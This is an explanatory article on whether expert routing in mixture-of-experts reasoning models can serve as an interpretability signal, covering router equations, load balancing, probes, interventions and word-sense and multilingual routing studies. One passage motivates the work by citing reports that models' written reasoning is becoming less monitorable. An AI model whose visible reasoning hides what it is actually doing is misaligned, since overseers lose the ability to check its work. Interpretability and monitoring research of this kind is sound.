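# Expert Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models as an Interpretability Signal

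## How a mixture-of-experts reasoning model routes its tokens

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, part of each layer consists of many small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token (a word or a fragment of a word). This lets developers build very large models that need fairly little computation to run. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's size as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for each token. In every MoE layer, a small component called the router picks the experts for each token.

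Anyone who runs the model can log these picks, which makes routing attractive for interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does from its internal workings. Many interpretability tools need training of their own. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the experts of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. That model's router already picks 8 of 128 experts in each layer, which gives a short list of active parts without extra training.

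It is an open question what routing indicates in a reasoning model, which writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. Routing may show when the model is planning or checking its work, or it may only reflect which words are in the text. Writers on the subject often conflate three claims: that an expert is associated with a behaviour, that a classifier can decode the behaviour from routing, and that routing controls the behaviour. Following one token through one layer helps show why each claim needs its own evidence.

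### One token, one layer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Researchers call it the residual stream as it moves through the stack, because every layer reads it and adds to it. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. An MoE model replaces the feed-forward part with a router and its experts.

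Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, write the steps as follows. The hidden state $h$ enters the layer, and the router multiplies it by a matrix $W$ that has one row per expert. The result is one raw score, or router logit, for each expert:

$$z = W h$$

A softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Top-k selection keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities and drops the rest. The layer then rescales the surviving probabilities so that they again add up to 1, which gives the gate weights:

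$$g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \in S$$

Only the experts in $S$ run. The layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the gate weights, and some models add one or more shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(h) + \sum_s E_s^{\text{shared}}(h)$$

The sum $y$ goes back into the residual stream, and the next layer routes the token again with its own router and experts. Expert 17 in one layer has no connection to expert 17 in the next.

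Take a toy layer with six experts and $k = 2$, and suppose the router produces these logits for a token:

| Expert | Router logit | Probability | Gate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.120 | not selected |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.538 | 0.731 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.027 | not selected |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.198 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.073 | not selected |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.044 | not selected |

The router selects the two experts with the highest probabilities, experts 2 and 4. Their probabilities sum to 0.736, and dividing each by that sum gives gate weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If expert 2 outputs (4, 0) and expert 4 outputs (0, 2), the routed sum is 0.731 × (4, 0) + 0.269 × (0, 2), or about (2.92, 0.54). Adding a shared expert's output of (1, 1) would give (3.92, 1.54).

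The routing trace consists of the logits, selected experts and gate weights for all tokens and layers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it has 48 × 128 = 6,144 logits and 384 selections per token. It excludes shared experts because the router does not select them.

Analyzing a router's logits can give quite different results from analyzing its selections. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that the top 8 experts hold 0.302 of the router's probability in Google's Gemma 4 and only 0.182 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In the Qwen model, more than four fifths of the probability is on experts that don't run, and rescaling multiplies the selected experts' shares by about 5.5. The logits therefore include scores for many experts that contributed nothing to the output, but they also show which experts were nearly selected, which a record of the experts that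 ran would omit.

### The models and their differences

A handful of open models recur in this research.

| Model | Total parameters | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 256 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 128 | 8 | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 128 | 8 | none |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 256 | 8 | 1 |
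| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 128 | 4 | none |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 25 billion | 128 | 8 | 1 |

*Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the selection counts for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives those for Qwen3.6. Sources disagree about whether Gemma 4 has a shared expert. The configuration table in *Routes of Reasoning* lists none, but the model card from its developer, Google DeepMind, lists one. This matters because the routing trace does not show what a shared expert contributes to the reasoning.

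The formulas vary too. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the gpt-oss models pick the top 4 experts and then apply the softmax only to those four. This gives the same gate weights as applying the softmax to all experts and rescaling the top four, because the full softmax's denominator cancels in the rescaling. Gemma 4 has a learnable scale for each expert, but *Training-Free Halving* found that all 3,840 scales were still at 1.000 ± 0.011 after training, so the equations above describe it well enough.

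DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek-R1 is built, instead passes each score separately through a sigmoid, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and then normalises over the selected experts. In the toy layer, the same two experts would be selected, but their gate weights would be about 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.73 and 0.27. Gate weights from a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model are therefore not on the same scale.

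The routing design is still changing, so a method that works on one generation of models may need rebuilding for the next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the sigmoid with the square root of a softplus and uses hash routing in the first few layers, where a fixed rule assigns experts according to the identity of the input token. In those layers, the routing trace cannot carry any information about reasoning beyond the token itself.

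### Why experts rarely specialise sharply

Without load balancing, a router may start sending most tokens to a few experts early in training. Those experts then get most of the training and improve, which makes the router select them even more often. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) describes the result as routing collapse, in which the model always selects the same few experts and the others are never trained enough to be useful. Uneven routing also slows computation when the experts are on different machines.

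The standard remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training tries to keep small:

$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is how often expert $i$ runs, and $p_i$ is its average routing probability. With four experts and one selection per token, $L$ equals 1 when tokens are split evenly among the experts and 4 when every token goes to the same expert with probability 1.

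How much the load-balancing penalty works against specialisation depends on which tokens the developer counts. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) explains that early MoE systems computed the penalty over very small batches, which often hold text from one domain. If a batch were all algebra, an expert devoted to algebra would receive many of the tokens, and the penalty would push them towards other experts. Qwen3 instead computes how often each expert is used over the global batch, which covers many subjects, so an expert can specialise in algebra as long as the total load is even across experts. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) treats the number of tokens counted as a separate setting in experiments on models with 3.4 to 43 billion parameters.

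DeepSeek-V3 balances load mostly with a bias on each expert instead of the penalty. The bias affects which experts are selected but not their gate weights. After every training step, the training procedure lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of idle ones. In the sigmoid version of the toy example, a bias of −0.3 on expert 2 would drop it below expert 1, so the layer would run experts 4 and 1 even though expert 2 had the highest raw score. The selections in a DeepSeek model therefore reflect both the token and a correction for past load.

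*DeepSeekMoE* warns that excessive load-balancing constraints hurt performance, and *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) describes some models as "over-dispersed", with routing probability spread too evenly across experts. Gemma 4's routing, by contrast, counts as concentrated on that paper's entropy measure. Even so, a researcher should expect to find experts in any of these models that run more often during some activity, but few that run only during that activity.

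### What the model writes while it works

The reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model produces before its final answer. DeepSeek-R1 puts special markers at its beginning and end, while the gpt-oss models write it to a separate channel with the label "analysis". A short invented example, for the problem of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, might run:

> I'll count the multiples of 3, then the multiples of 5, and add them. There are 33 and 20, so 53. Wait, does that count anything twice? 15 is in both lists. So 53 is too high; go back to the two counts and take off the multiples of 15. There are 6 of those, which gives 47. Test it on 1 to 15: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15, seven numbers, and 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. Good, 47.

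The first sentence is planning, since it proposes a way to proceed and computes nothing. The question about double counting and the final test on the smaller range are both verification. Between them is backtracking, where 53 is dropped and the text returns to an earlier step. The rest is mostly execution, which means carrying out steps. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng use a scheme of six such behaviours, in which "reflection" covers both checking and revising.

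Real traces are longer and much more repetitive. Wang and colleagues print one in which Qwen3-30B-A3B calculates a man's speed against a current, given his speed with it. The model quickly reaches the correct answer, 8 km/h, then derives it three more ways, and the full trace has 108 sentence-sized segments. Researchers call this overthinking, and it is one practical reason to want a signal of what a model is doing at each point.

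### Three kinds of evidence

The simplest evidence linking an expert to a behaviour is how often the expert runs during that behaviour. For example, an expert might run on 6 per cent of all tokens but on 20 per cent of the tokens in planning sentences. With thousands of layer–expert pairs to search, some associations like this will turn up by chance. A sensible check is to shuffle the behaviour labels within each trace and see how strong the associations are then. Even if an association survives this check, the expert may be responding to phrases common in planning sentences, such as "let's try", to the subject matter, or to something else that goes with planning.

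Decoding works in the opposite direction, predicting behaviour from routing. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a total for each label by multiplying each internal value by a learned weight and adding up the results, then predicts the label with the highest total. Researchers train the probe on traces from some problems and test it on traces from others. Accurate predictions on the test problems show that the internal values contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

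Two measures of success recur, macro-F1 and AUC. Macro-F1 is the average of a score computed for each behaviour, so rare behaviours count as much as common ones. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the true cases and avoiding false alarms. In *Routes of Reasoning*, a classifier that always guesses the most common behaviour has a macro-F1 of 0.096, although by calculation it would be right on roughly 40 per cent of tokens. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn true case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

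A successful linear probe on router logits is only modestly impressive, because the logits are a linear function of the hidden state, $z = Wh$. Any weighted sum of the logits is also a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, so a linear probe on a router's input could, in principle, find anything that a linear probe on that router's logits finds. The experiment can measure how much information survives the reduction from 2,048 numbers to 128, and whether the routing adds anything to what a classifier could learn from the words alone.

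Of the three methods, only intervention directly tests whether routing controls the model's output. Researchers edit the router's scores while the model is running so that certain experts always or never run, or they scale the experts' gate weights. They then compare the new output with the old. They also need to try the same edit on randomly chosen experts, because almost any disturbance of a network has some effect.

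Even a clean result leaves some doubt, because no such edit affects only one expert. In the toy layer under the softmax rule, suppressing expert 2 causes expert 1 to be selected in its place and raises the gate weight of expert 4 from 0.27 to 0.62. Every later router then receives an altered hidden state and may also select different experts. A change in behaviour therefore shows that the edit matters, but not that the suppressed expert normally produces that behaviour. A null result is also ambiguous, because other experts may have compensated for the suppressed one.

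Research papers tend to report associations first and then interventions. In *Two Experts Are All You Need*, Wang and colleagues rank experts by how closely they are associated with the markers around the reasoning trace, then amplify the top two and measure accuracy. They call these two "cognitive experts", a term they describe as a hypothetical construct with only empirical support. *Routes of Reasoning* covers all three kinds of evidence and distinguishes between them, noting that associations "do not by themselves establish what an expert causally controls".

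### Why look at routing when the reasoning is written down

Reading a reasoning model's trace may not remain a reliable way to find out what the model is doing. OpenAI's "Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra", published in September 2026 with the company's flagship model, reports lower monitorability, meaning that the written reasoning shows an observer less of what the model is doing. Routing is at least part of the computation that produces the output, whereas a written explanation can leave things out.

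Routing does not yet offer a check that is independent of the trace. *Routes of Reasoning* uses another language model, GPT-5.5, to assign behaviour labels by reading the trace. A probe trained on these labels learns to predict the behaviour the text appears to show. The labels cannot be used to test whether the probe would still be right when the text does not reflect the computation.

The other limit is access, because logging the router requires running the model or at least having access to the software that runs it. *Seeing but Not Thinking*, for instance, wrapped the router inside vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, to record and change the router's logits. OpenAI published the weights of the gpt-oss models, so outsiders can record their routing alongside their full reasoning traces. Customers of a closed model receive only its output, and any routing record stays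 with the developer.

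## Whether routers respond to words or to meaning

Reasoning models often write "wait" when they check their work. If a router sent every "wait" to the same experts, its routing trace would seem to track checking, but searching the text for the word would give the same information. Routing adds information only if it also varies with what a word means or does in context. Researchers were studying this before reasoning models existed, and until 2024 most concluded that routing depends mainly on the token itself.

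### Token-dependent routing in earlier models

Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, passed a batch of text through an encoder-decoder model with 32 experts per MoE layer and inspected by hand which tokens went to which experts. In the encoder, which reads the input, some experts mostly received punctuation, and others verbs, proper names or numbers. The team picked these examples out of many experts with no clear pattern, so the examples don't show how common such specialisation was.

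Zoph and colleagues also measured the entropy of the routing for the placeholder tokens that mark blanks in the training text. Entropy is low when a few experts receive most of the tokens and highest when all experts receive equal shares. It was between 1.2 and 2.2 in the encoder layers, equivalent to an even spread over roughly 3 to 9 experts. In every decoder layer it was 3.4, close to the 3.5 of an even spread over all 32 experts. They suspect that the training task caused the decoder's result, since placeholders make up a large share of what the decoder processes. So the result may not apply to current models, which have only a decoder and learn from ordinary text.

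Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, looked for specialisation by topic. Their model, Mixtral 8x7B, selects 2 of 8 experts in each layer. They counted how often each expert in the first, middle and last layers ran on different parts of The Pile, a large text collection. The distributions were very similar for scientific papers from ArXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems had a different distribution, and the difference was marginal. Surface form had a clearer effect, since indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers.

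Neighbouring tokens in Mixtral also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24 to 28 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent under random assignment. The tokens of one sentence are therefore not independent observations, which affects any statistics on reasoning traces.

*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) made the strongest case for token-dependent routing. In its model, the token "ed" went to a few fixed experts, although it ends words as different as "preferred" and "led". The paper called this "context-independent specialization", and it explained some apparent specialisation by subject. Expert 21, for example, often processed mathematics and code, but the tokens it received most often included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both.

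Xue and colleagues also compared checkpoints from different stages of training. The routing preferences were almost identical, even though the team had cut the share of code in the training data from 52.25 to 20 per cent during training. They infer that routing settles early and changes little afterwards.

These measurements average over all the contexts in which a token occurs. They show that the router tends to send a token to particular experts, but they can't rule out that context affects the selection among those experts. OpenMoE was also a weak model. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 26.2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25 per cent, so it may have represented little meaning for the router to use.

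Not every model of the period behaved this way. Xue and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, but not in Mixtral. They suggest that Mixtral's developers started from a trained model without experts, whose hidden states already represented meaning. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) reported high specialisation in their own model and analysed it by domain as well as vocabulary.

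### The same word in two senses

A more direct test keeps the word fixed and changes its meaning. The Words-in-Context dataset pairs sentences that share a word and labels whether the word has the same sense in both. For instance, "carry" has different senses in a sentence about camping gear and one about sound carrying over water. A router that responded only to the token would choose the same experts for "carry" in both sentences.

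*Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas, 2024) uses this dataset and three others to study Switch Transformers, encoder–decoder models with 8 to 128 experts per layer. One test checks whether words that people rate as similar are also routed similarly. In the encoder, the average correlation was 0.28 when the words were input alone and 0.38 when they were input in their sentences.

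In the decoder, the average correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. Context raised the correlation by about 0.1 in the models with 64 and 128 experts but halved it in the model with 32. Arnold and colleagues conclude that token identity is the stable basis of routing and that context refines it.

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, ran the word-sense test on DeepSeek-R1 and five other models, including Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B. They took about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word and asked each model to define that word in its context. They ended each prompt with the start of the model's answer, which stopped at the shared word. For DeepSeek-R1, this start was the opening of a reasoning trace. Because both prompts in a pair ended with the same few words, a difference in routing at the end had to come from the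 sentence earlier in the prompt.

For each layer, Olson and colleagues counted how many experts the two prompts had in common and corrected the count for chance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

Here $o$ is the number of shared experts, $k$ the number selected per token and $N$ the number available. If a router picked experts at random, each of the $k$ experts for the second prompt would have a $k/N$ chance of being among those for the first, so the expected overlap would be $k^2/N$. A score of 0 means the overlap equals this expected value, and 1 means the two selections are identical.

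DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so the overlap expected by chance is 64/256, or 0.25. If two prompts share 6 experts, the score is (6 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.74. For Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8, the expected overlap is 0.5. Two prompts that share half their experts would score 0.33 in Mixtral and 0.48 in DeepSeek-R1, because a match is less likely to be due to chance when there are 256 experts.

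The correction assumes that all experts are used equally often. Real routers use some experts more than others, so even unrelated tokens would tend to score above 0. The scores are therefore easier to interpret by comparing same-sense pairs with different-sense pairs than by reading them as absolute values.

In all six models, the experts selected for a word overlapped more when the word had the same sense in both sentences (p < 0.001, averaged over layers). The gap was largest in the middle layers, and DeepSeek-R1 showed the clearest and most consistent pattern. Routing in these models is therefore not a fixed lookup from token to expert.

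The effect is small, however. The highest value marked on the chart of these gaps is 0.06, which in DeepSeek-R1 would be about 0.06 × 7.75, or slightly less than half an expert per layer. Overlap for different senses was also far above chance, on a scale that runs from about 0.4 to 0.8 for the two DeepSeek models. So the selection seems to depend mostly on the word and the fixed wording before it, with a modest adjustment for the rest of the context. That adjustment may not be for word sense specifically, since sentences that use a word in the same sense are also more likely to share a topic.

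Olson and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the sentence the same and changing the word. They replaced "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" with either the synonym "splendid" or "notable", which has a different meaning. Overlap with the original was higher for the synonym in all six models (p < 0.0001). This is weaker evidence that context matters, because "glorious" and "splendid" may have similar hidden states before the model takes in the rest of the sentence. OpenMoE, the main example of context-independent routing, also had "can", "will" and "would" among the tokens it most often sent to one expert.

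Both Mixtral models passed the two tests, so they differ from DeepSeek-R1 in degree. Larger models generally had larger gaps, but they also tended to have more experts. Olson and colleagues suggest that earlier models, with 8 to 32 experts, may have had too few for fine-grained specialisation to appear. They add that training differences, which developers often leave undocumented, could affect routing.

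Six models are too few to separate these explanations. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 16 experts and 109 billion parameters, showed a pronounced effect, which suggests that the number of experts does not fully explain it. But Scout selects only one routed expert per token, so two prompts either match completely or not at all in a given layer, and its results were much noisier.

### The experts that recur around "Wait"

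Olson and colleagues' third experiment, a qualitative case study, bears more directly on reasoning behaviour. They had DeepSeek-R1 try to tune crystals to start a reactor in DiscoveryWorld, a simulated environment for testing scientific problem-solving. Over 100 steps, they collected 200,000 tokens, each with the hidden state that entered the router in layer 7. They chose this layer as a compromise between early layers, where tokens map clearly to experts, and later layers, where selection is more varied.

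They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 28,672 features on these hidden states and found the feature that was most active on "Wait". "Bet", "probably" and "attempt" also activated it, which they interpret as a pattern of double-checking and uncertainty. For ten of the tokens that activated the feature, they listed the five experts that ran most often. Experts 81, 89, 133, 136 and 138 each appear in at least five of the ten lists. Olson and colleagues conclude that experts also specialise by "thought process" and write that experts "control the presence of high level reasoning".

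Olson and colleagues' own baseline makes this hard to accept. Without the autoencoder, they looked up which tokens experts 81, 89 and 138 process most. All three lists include "reactor", "microscope" and "frequency", which come from the task and have no particular link to checking. They present this as a reason to use the autoencoder, since the raw lists reveal little about the reasoning process. But an observer who sees expert 89 run still can't tell whether the model is expressing doubt or processing a task word such as "microscope".

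The expert lists for single tokens raise further doubts. A few of them are:

| Token | Five most frequent experts in layer 7 |
|---|---|
| Wait | 81, 89, 95, 133, 136 |
| wait | 47, 133, 138, 148, 183 |
| attempt | 15, 81, 89, 95, 133 |
| probably | 48, 57, 101, 136, 138 |
| hypothesis | 11, 15, 81, 89, 90 |
| 559 | 11, 15, 69, 90, 136 |

The expert lists for "Wait" and "wait" share only expert 133. If the router responded to the act of reconsidering, the lists should overlap more, even though the two forms may occur in different kinds of sentence. The list for "attempt" is also identical under the "Wait" feature and the separate "wait" feature. This suggests that the lists count every use of a token, not only those where the feature was active. If so, they mainly show that particular tokens tend to go to particular experts, as Xue and colleagues had already found.

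Experts also recur outside reasoning. Olson and colleagues looked at another feature, selected because it was most active on "UUID", a technical term for an identifier. Six of the ten tokens listed for this feature have the same five experts. These six tokens include "combining", "formatted" and the numbers 559 and 854, which share no obvious reasoning function.

The experiment therefore gives tentative evidence that certain experts are associated with a group of tokens, but only in one layer, on one task, and for a few features that the researchers selected by hand. It doesn't test whether those experts control the model's behaviour, because nobody switched them off or forced them on. A stronger test of association would compare the same words in passages that check something and passages that don't, and later studies of reasoning behaviours include controls for wording. *Investigating Expert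 Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* proposes a more systematic use of sparse autoencoders, in an index that measures how far experts specialise by meaning. It describes the extent of such specialisation as still unclear.

### The same meaning in different languages

Translation changes a text's words but keeps its meaning, so it complements the word-sense test. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on a reading-comprehension dataset that exists in many languages. For each language and layer, they calculated how often each expert ran, then compared these distributions between languages. The distributions were most similar in the middle layers and diverged towards the first and last layers. Chen and colleagues note that a 2025 study by Bandarkar and others found the same pattern.

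Related languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian, also had more similar routing than distant ones. However, these comparisons use each expert's total use across a whole language, and two languages could have the same totals even if a sentence and its translation went to different experts. The similarity in the middle layers is therefore only indirect evidence that routing there follows meaning.

Chen and colleagues followed this up with an intervention. They identified experts that ran mainly for one language and suppressed them by setting their router logits to −10⁹. They then gave the model mathematics problems in that language and measured its accuracy and how consistently it answered in the right language. The results for Swahili and French, in per cent, were:

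| Layers with suppressed experts | Swahili: accuracy | Swahili: right language | French: accuracy | French: right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 90.8 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| Early | 6.8 | 95.6 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| Middle | 48.0 | 88.8 | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| Late | 20.4 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 3.6 |

Suppressing the early Swahili experts left the model hardly able to solve problems in Swahili. In Chen and colleagues' examples, it misread the conditions of a problem. When the late French experts were suppressed, the model solved slightly more problems than before but rarely kept to French. Suppressing the experts of other languages had little effect on either measure, so general disruption can't explain these drops.

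The weak effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret because those layers contain fewer experts that belong mainly to one language, so the edit removed less there. Another experiment suggests that middle-layer routing affects performance across languages. Raising the scores of shared experts linked to English in those layers increased average accuracy across six other languages from 80.8 to 82.7 per cent on another set of mathematics problems. The same kind of edit in early or late layers reduced performance.

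*ST-MoE* found no such link between experts and languages; experts in its multilingual model handled English, Japanese, French and Chinese indiscriminately. The paper attributes this to balancing load within small groups of text. Each group usually held two to four sequences in at most a few languages, so balancing pushed every expert to handle every language. Qwen3 balances load over the global batch, which doesn't create that pressure, so some of the disagreement between older and newer studies may reflect differences in training.

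The difference between layers probably comes from what the router receives. Jiang and colleagues point out that hidden states in the first layer are closely related to the input token, and those in the last layer to the output token. Hidden states in the middle layers are further from both. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) argues more generally that tokens with similar hidden states get similar experts because routers are linear.

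A router doesn't use everything in the hidden state, though. Qwen3-30B-A3B's router reduces 2,048 numbers to 128 logits, so at least 1,920 dimensions of the hidden state have no effect on its scores. For example, a router whose weight matrix has the two rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) ignores the third number in the hidden state.

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* uses this fact to split each hidden state into a part that determines the routing and a part that the router can't detect. It reports that, in six MoE architectures, the undetected part preserves token identity, language and position, while the part that determines routing represents a more abstract function. The same token, such as a colon, also took different paths through the experts in different contexts.

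This is a stronger claim for meaning than the word-sense test supports, but the two kinds of result are compatible. Information about a token or language can be present both in the part of the hidden state that the router detects and in the part it doesn't, so it can still influence routing. Chen and colleagues found that language influences routing in the early and late layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. An expert in those layers that seems to respond to a reasoning behaviour may therefore be responding to the words the model uses to express it.

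## Whether an expert has one describable job

A researcher who calls part of a model a "planning expert" assumes that the expert has one main job and that a person can describe it. But the association behind the name shows only that the expert runs more often during planning than at other times, which would also be true of an expert that handles planning, French place names and chemical formulas. Reasoning traces on algebra problems contain no French place names, so routing counts from those traces would not reveal that the expert also handles them.

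Several papers from 2026 disagree about which kind of expert is typical. They also use "specialisation" differently, to mean the tokens an expert receives, what it computes from them, or what the model does worse without it.

### The argument from geometry

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues argue that specialisation is a by-product of how a model arranges its hidden states. The argument starts from the router's linearity. For two tokens with hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$, the difference between their logits is

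$$W h_1 - W h_2 = W (h_1 - h_2)$$

Two tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores and usually go to the same experts. This step doesn't refer to meaning, so if an expert receives mostly medical text, it is because training placed the hidden states of medical text near one another.

A router ignores some directions of the hidden state, so an expert may receive tokens that the model represents quite differently from one another.

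How small the difference in logits must be depends on how strongly $W$ can stretch a vector. The general limit is too loose to be useful, so Wang and colleagues prove a tighter one that concentrates on the directions in which real hidden states vary most. If $\Pi$ is the projection onto those directions,

$$\|W h_1 - W h_2\| \le \|W \Pi\| \, \|\Pi (h_1 - h_2)\| + \|W (I - \Pi)(h_1 - h_2)\|$$

The factor $\|W \Pi\|$ measures how strongly the router responds to the main directions, and the next factor measures how far apart the two tokens are along them. The last term covers all other directions and is small if the main ones account for most of the variation.

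Wang and colleagues compared pairs of tokens from web text in the middle layer of five models. Pairs with close hidden states had close router logits in all five, but some pairs with distant hidden states also had close logits. Close logits don't guarantee the same selection, because top-k selection has a sharp cut-off. If only one place is left and the next two experts have logits of 1.00 and 0.99, a tiny change can alter which one is selected.

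The same reasoning can explain specialisation by subject. The team compared 100 passages of web text with 100 of mathematics. Passages with similar average hidden states used similar experts, and passages from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states. Mathematics can therefore have its own pattern of expert use even if no part of the router specifically detects it.

Load balancing also affects what the router responds to. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a part $\mu$ shared by all tokens and a token-specific part. The shared part adds the same vector $W\mu$ to every token's logits, which pushes all tokens towards the same experts. A load-balancing loss counteracts this by training the router weights $W$ until $W\mu$ is nearly equal for all experts. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the softmax nor the top-k selection, so the shared part then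 has almost no effect on routing.

In gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, hidden states grow more alike with depth, and the router suppresses their shared direction. Wang and colleagues found no such suppression in Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced load without a loss term. They suggest this suppression may explain why balancing over small batches can erase specialisation, because the shared direction changes from batch to batch and this keeps the router from settling on the informative directions.

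An expert could still have a describable job. If a model placed all its planning tokens in one region of hidden-state space, a linear router could easily send them to one expert. Whether experts have describable jobs therefore depends on whether the regions routed to them match categories people would recognise. Wang and colleagues report three cases in which they don't.

### Mismatches with human categories

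The first case uses solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 reasoning models. The numbers that identify experts are not comparable between models, so Wang and colleagues ran all the solutions through the same MoE model. They did this with three MoE models and averaged the results. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of expert use. They calculated the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in either. Two sets of eight experts with six in common would have an overlap of 6/10, or 60 per cent.

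Different models' solutions to the same problem overlapped in routing by about 60 per cent. This was no more than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems, and far less than the overlap between one model's repeated solutions to the same problem. The source of the text thus affected routing about as much as its mathematical content did.

The 60 per cent overlap means little by itself, because two random sets would overlap by about as much if each contained three quarters of a layer's experts. Comparing the different kinds of pairs is more informative, and it mainly provides evidence against experts that specialise in particular mathematical content. Experts for reasoning behaviours could also produce some of the differences between models, since models may differ in how often they plan or check.

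Wang and colleagues gave a model called Ling-mini pairs of prompts, such as one asking for a plain-language explanation of a concept and another asking for a mathematical explanation of the same concept. Expert use was nearly identical while the model processed the two prompts. Once it began to write, expert use diverged sharply for some pairs and stayed similar for others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which would happen.

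In the third case, a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon used the same experts in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b. To test the extent of this overlap, the team kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by how much the model used them on a single handwritten paragraph. This raised the model's prediction loss on prompts by less than 10 per cent across four topics, but it raised the loss on generated answers substantially.

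Wang and colleagues suspect that the deep layers converge because gpt-oss begins every response with the same few formatting tokens. ERNIE-4.5, a similar model without a reasoning stage, didn't show this convergence. A researcher who tested only prompts would have concluded that 20 experts per layer did almost nothing, although the model needed them to write its reasoning.

### Many narrow jobs in one expert

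If each expert serves a region of hidden-state space, the next step is to list what that region contains. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) do this with sparse autoencoders in *RouterInterp*. They first argue that text contains far more narrow topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so many of them must share an expert. The topics that share an expert are related under what they call the domain specialisation hypothesis, but mostly unrelated under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, which they favour.

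The name comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting features that rarely occur together share neurons. Lasy and colleagues argue that experts may benefit from the same arrangement. Bruises and diodes seldom appear in the same passage, so one expert could process both with little interference. A load-balancing loss computed over small batches would also push each expert to handle several subjects, since it spreads each subject across many experts.

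To test whether autoencoder features account for routing, they trained one classifier per expert to predict whether the router would select it. The classifier's input was the list of active features in the residual stream at the start of the layer. They compared this with predictions from the tokens themselves and from two other compact versions of the hidden state, with these macro-F1 scores:

| Input to the classifier | OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
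|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest entries of the hidden state | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Largest principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The last three rows use the same number of active values per token, 32 for OLMoE and 128 for gpt-oss. Without this limit, the comparison would be trivial, because a linear classifier given the router's full input could nearly reproduce the router. The result shows that autoencoder features describe routing compactly and, in gpt-oss-20b, the words alone describe it poorly.

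The scores for gpt-oss-20b vary by layer:

| Input to the classifier | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and previous token | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.356 | 0.406 | 0.411 |
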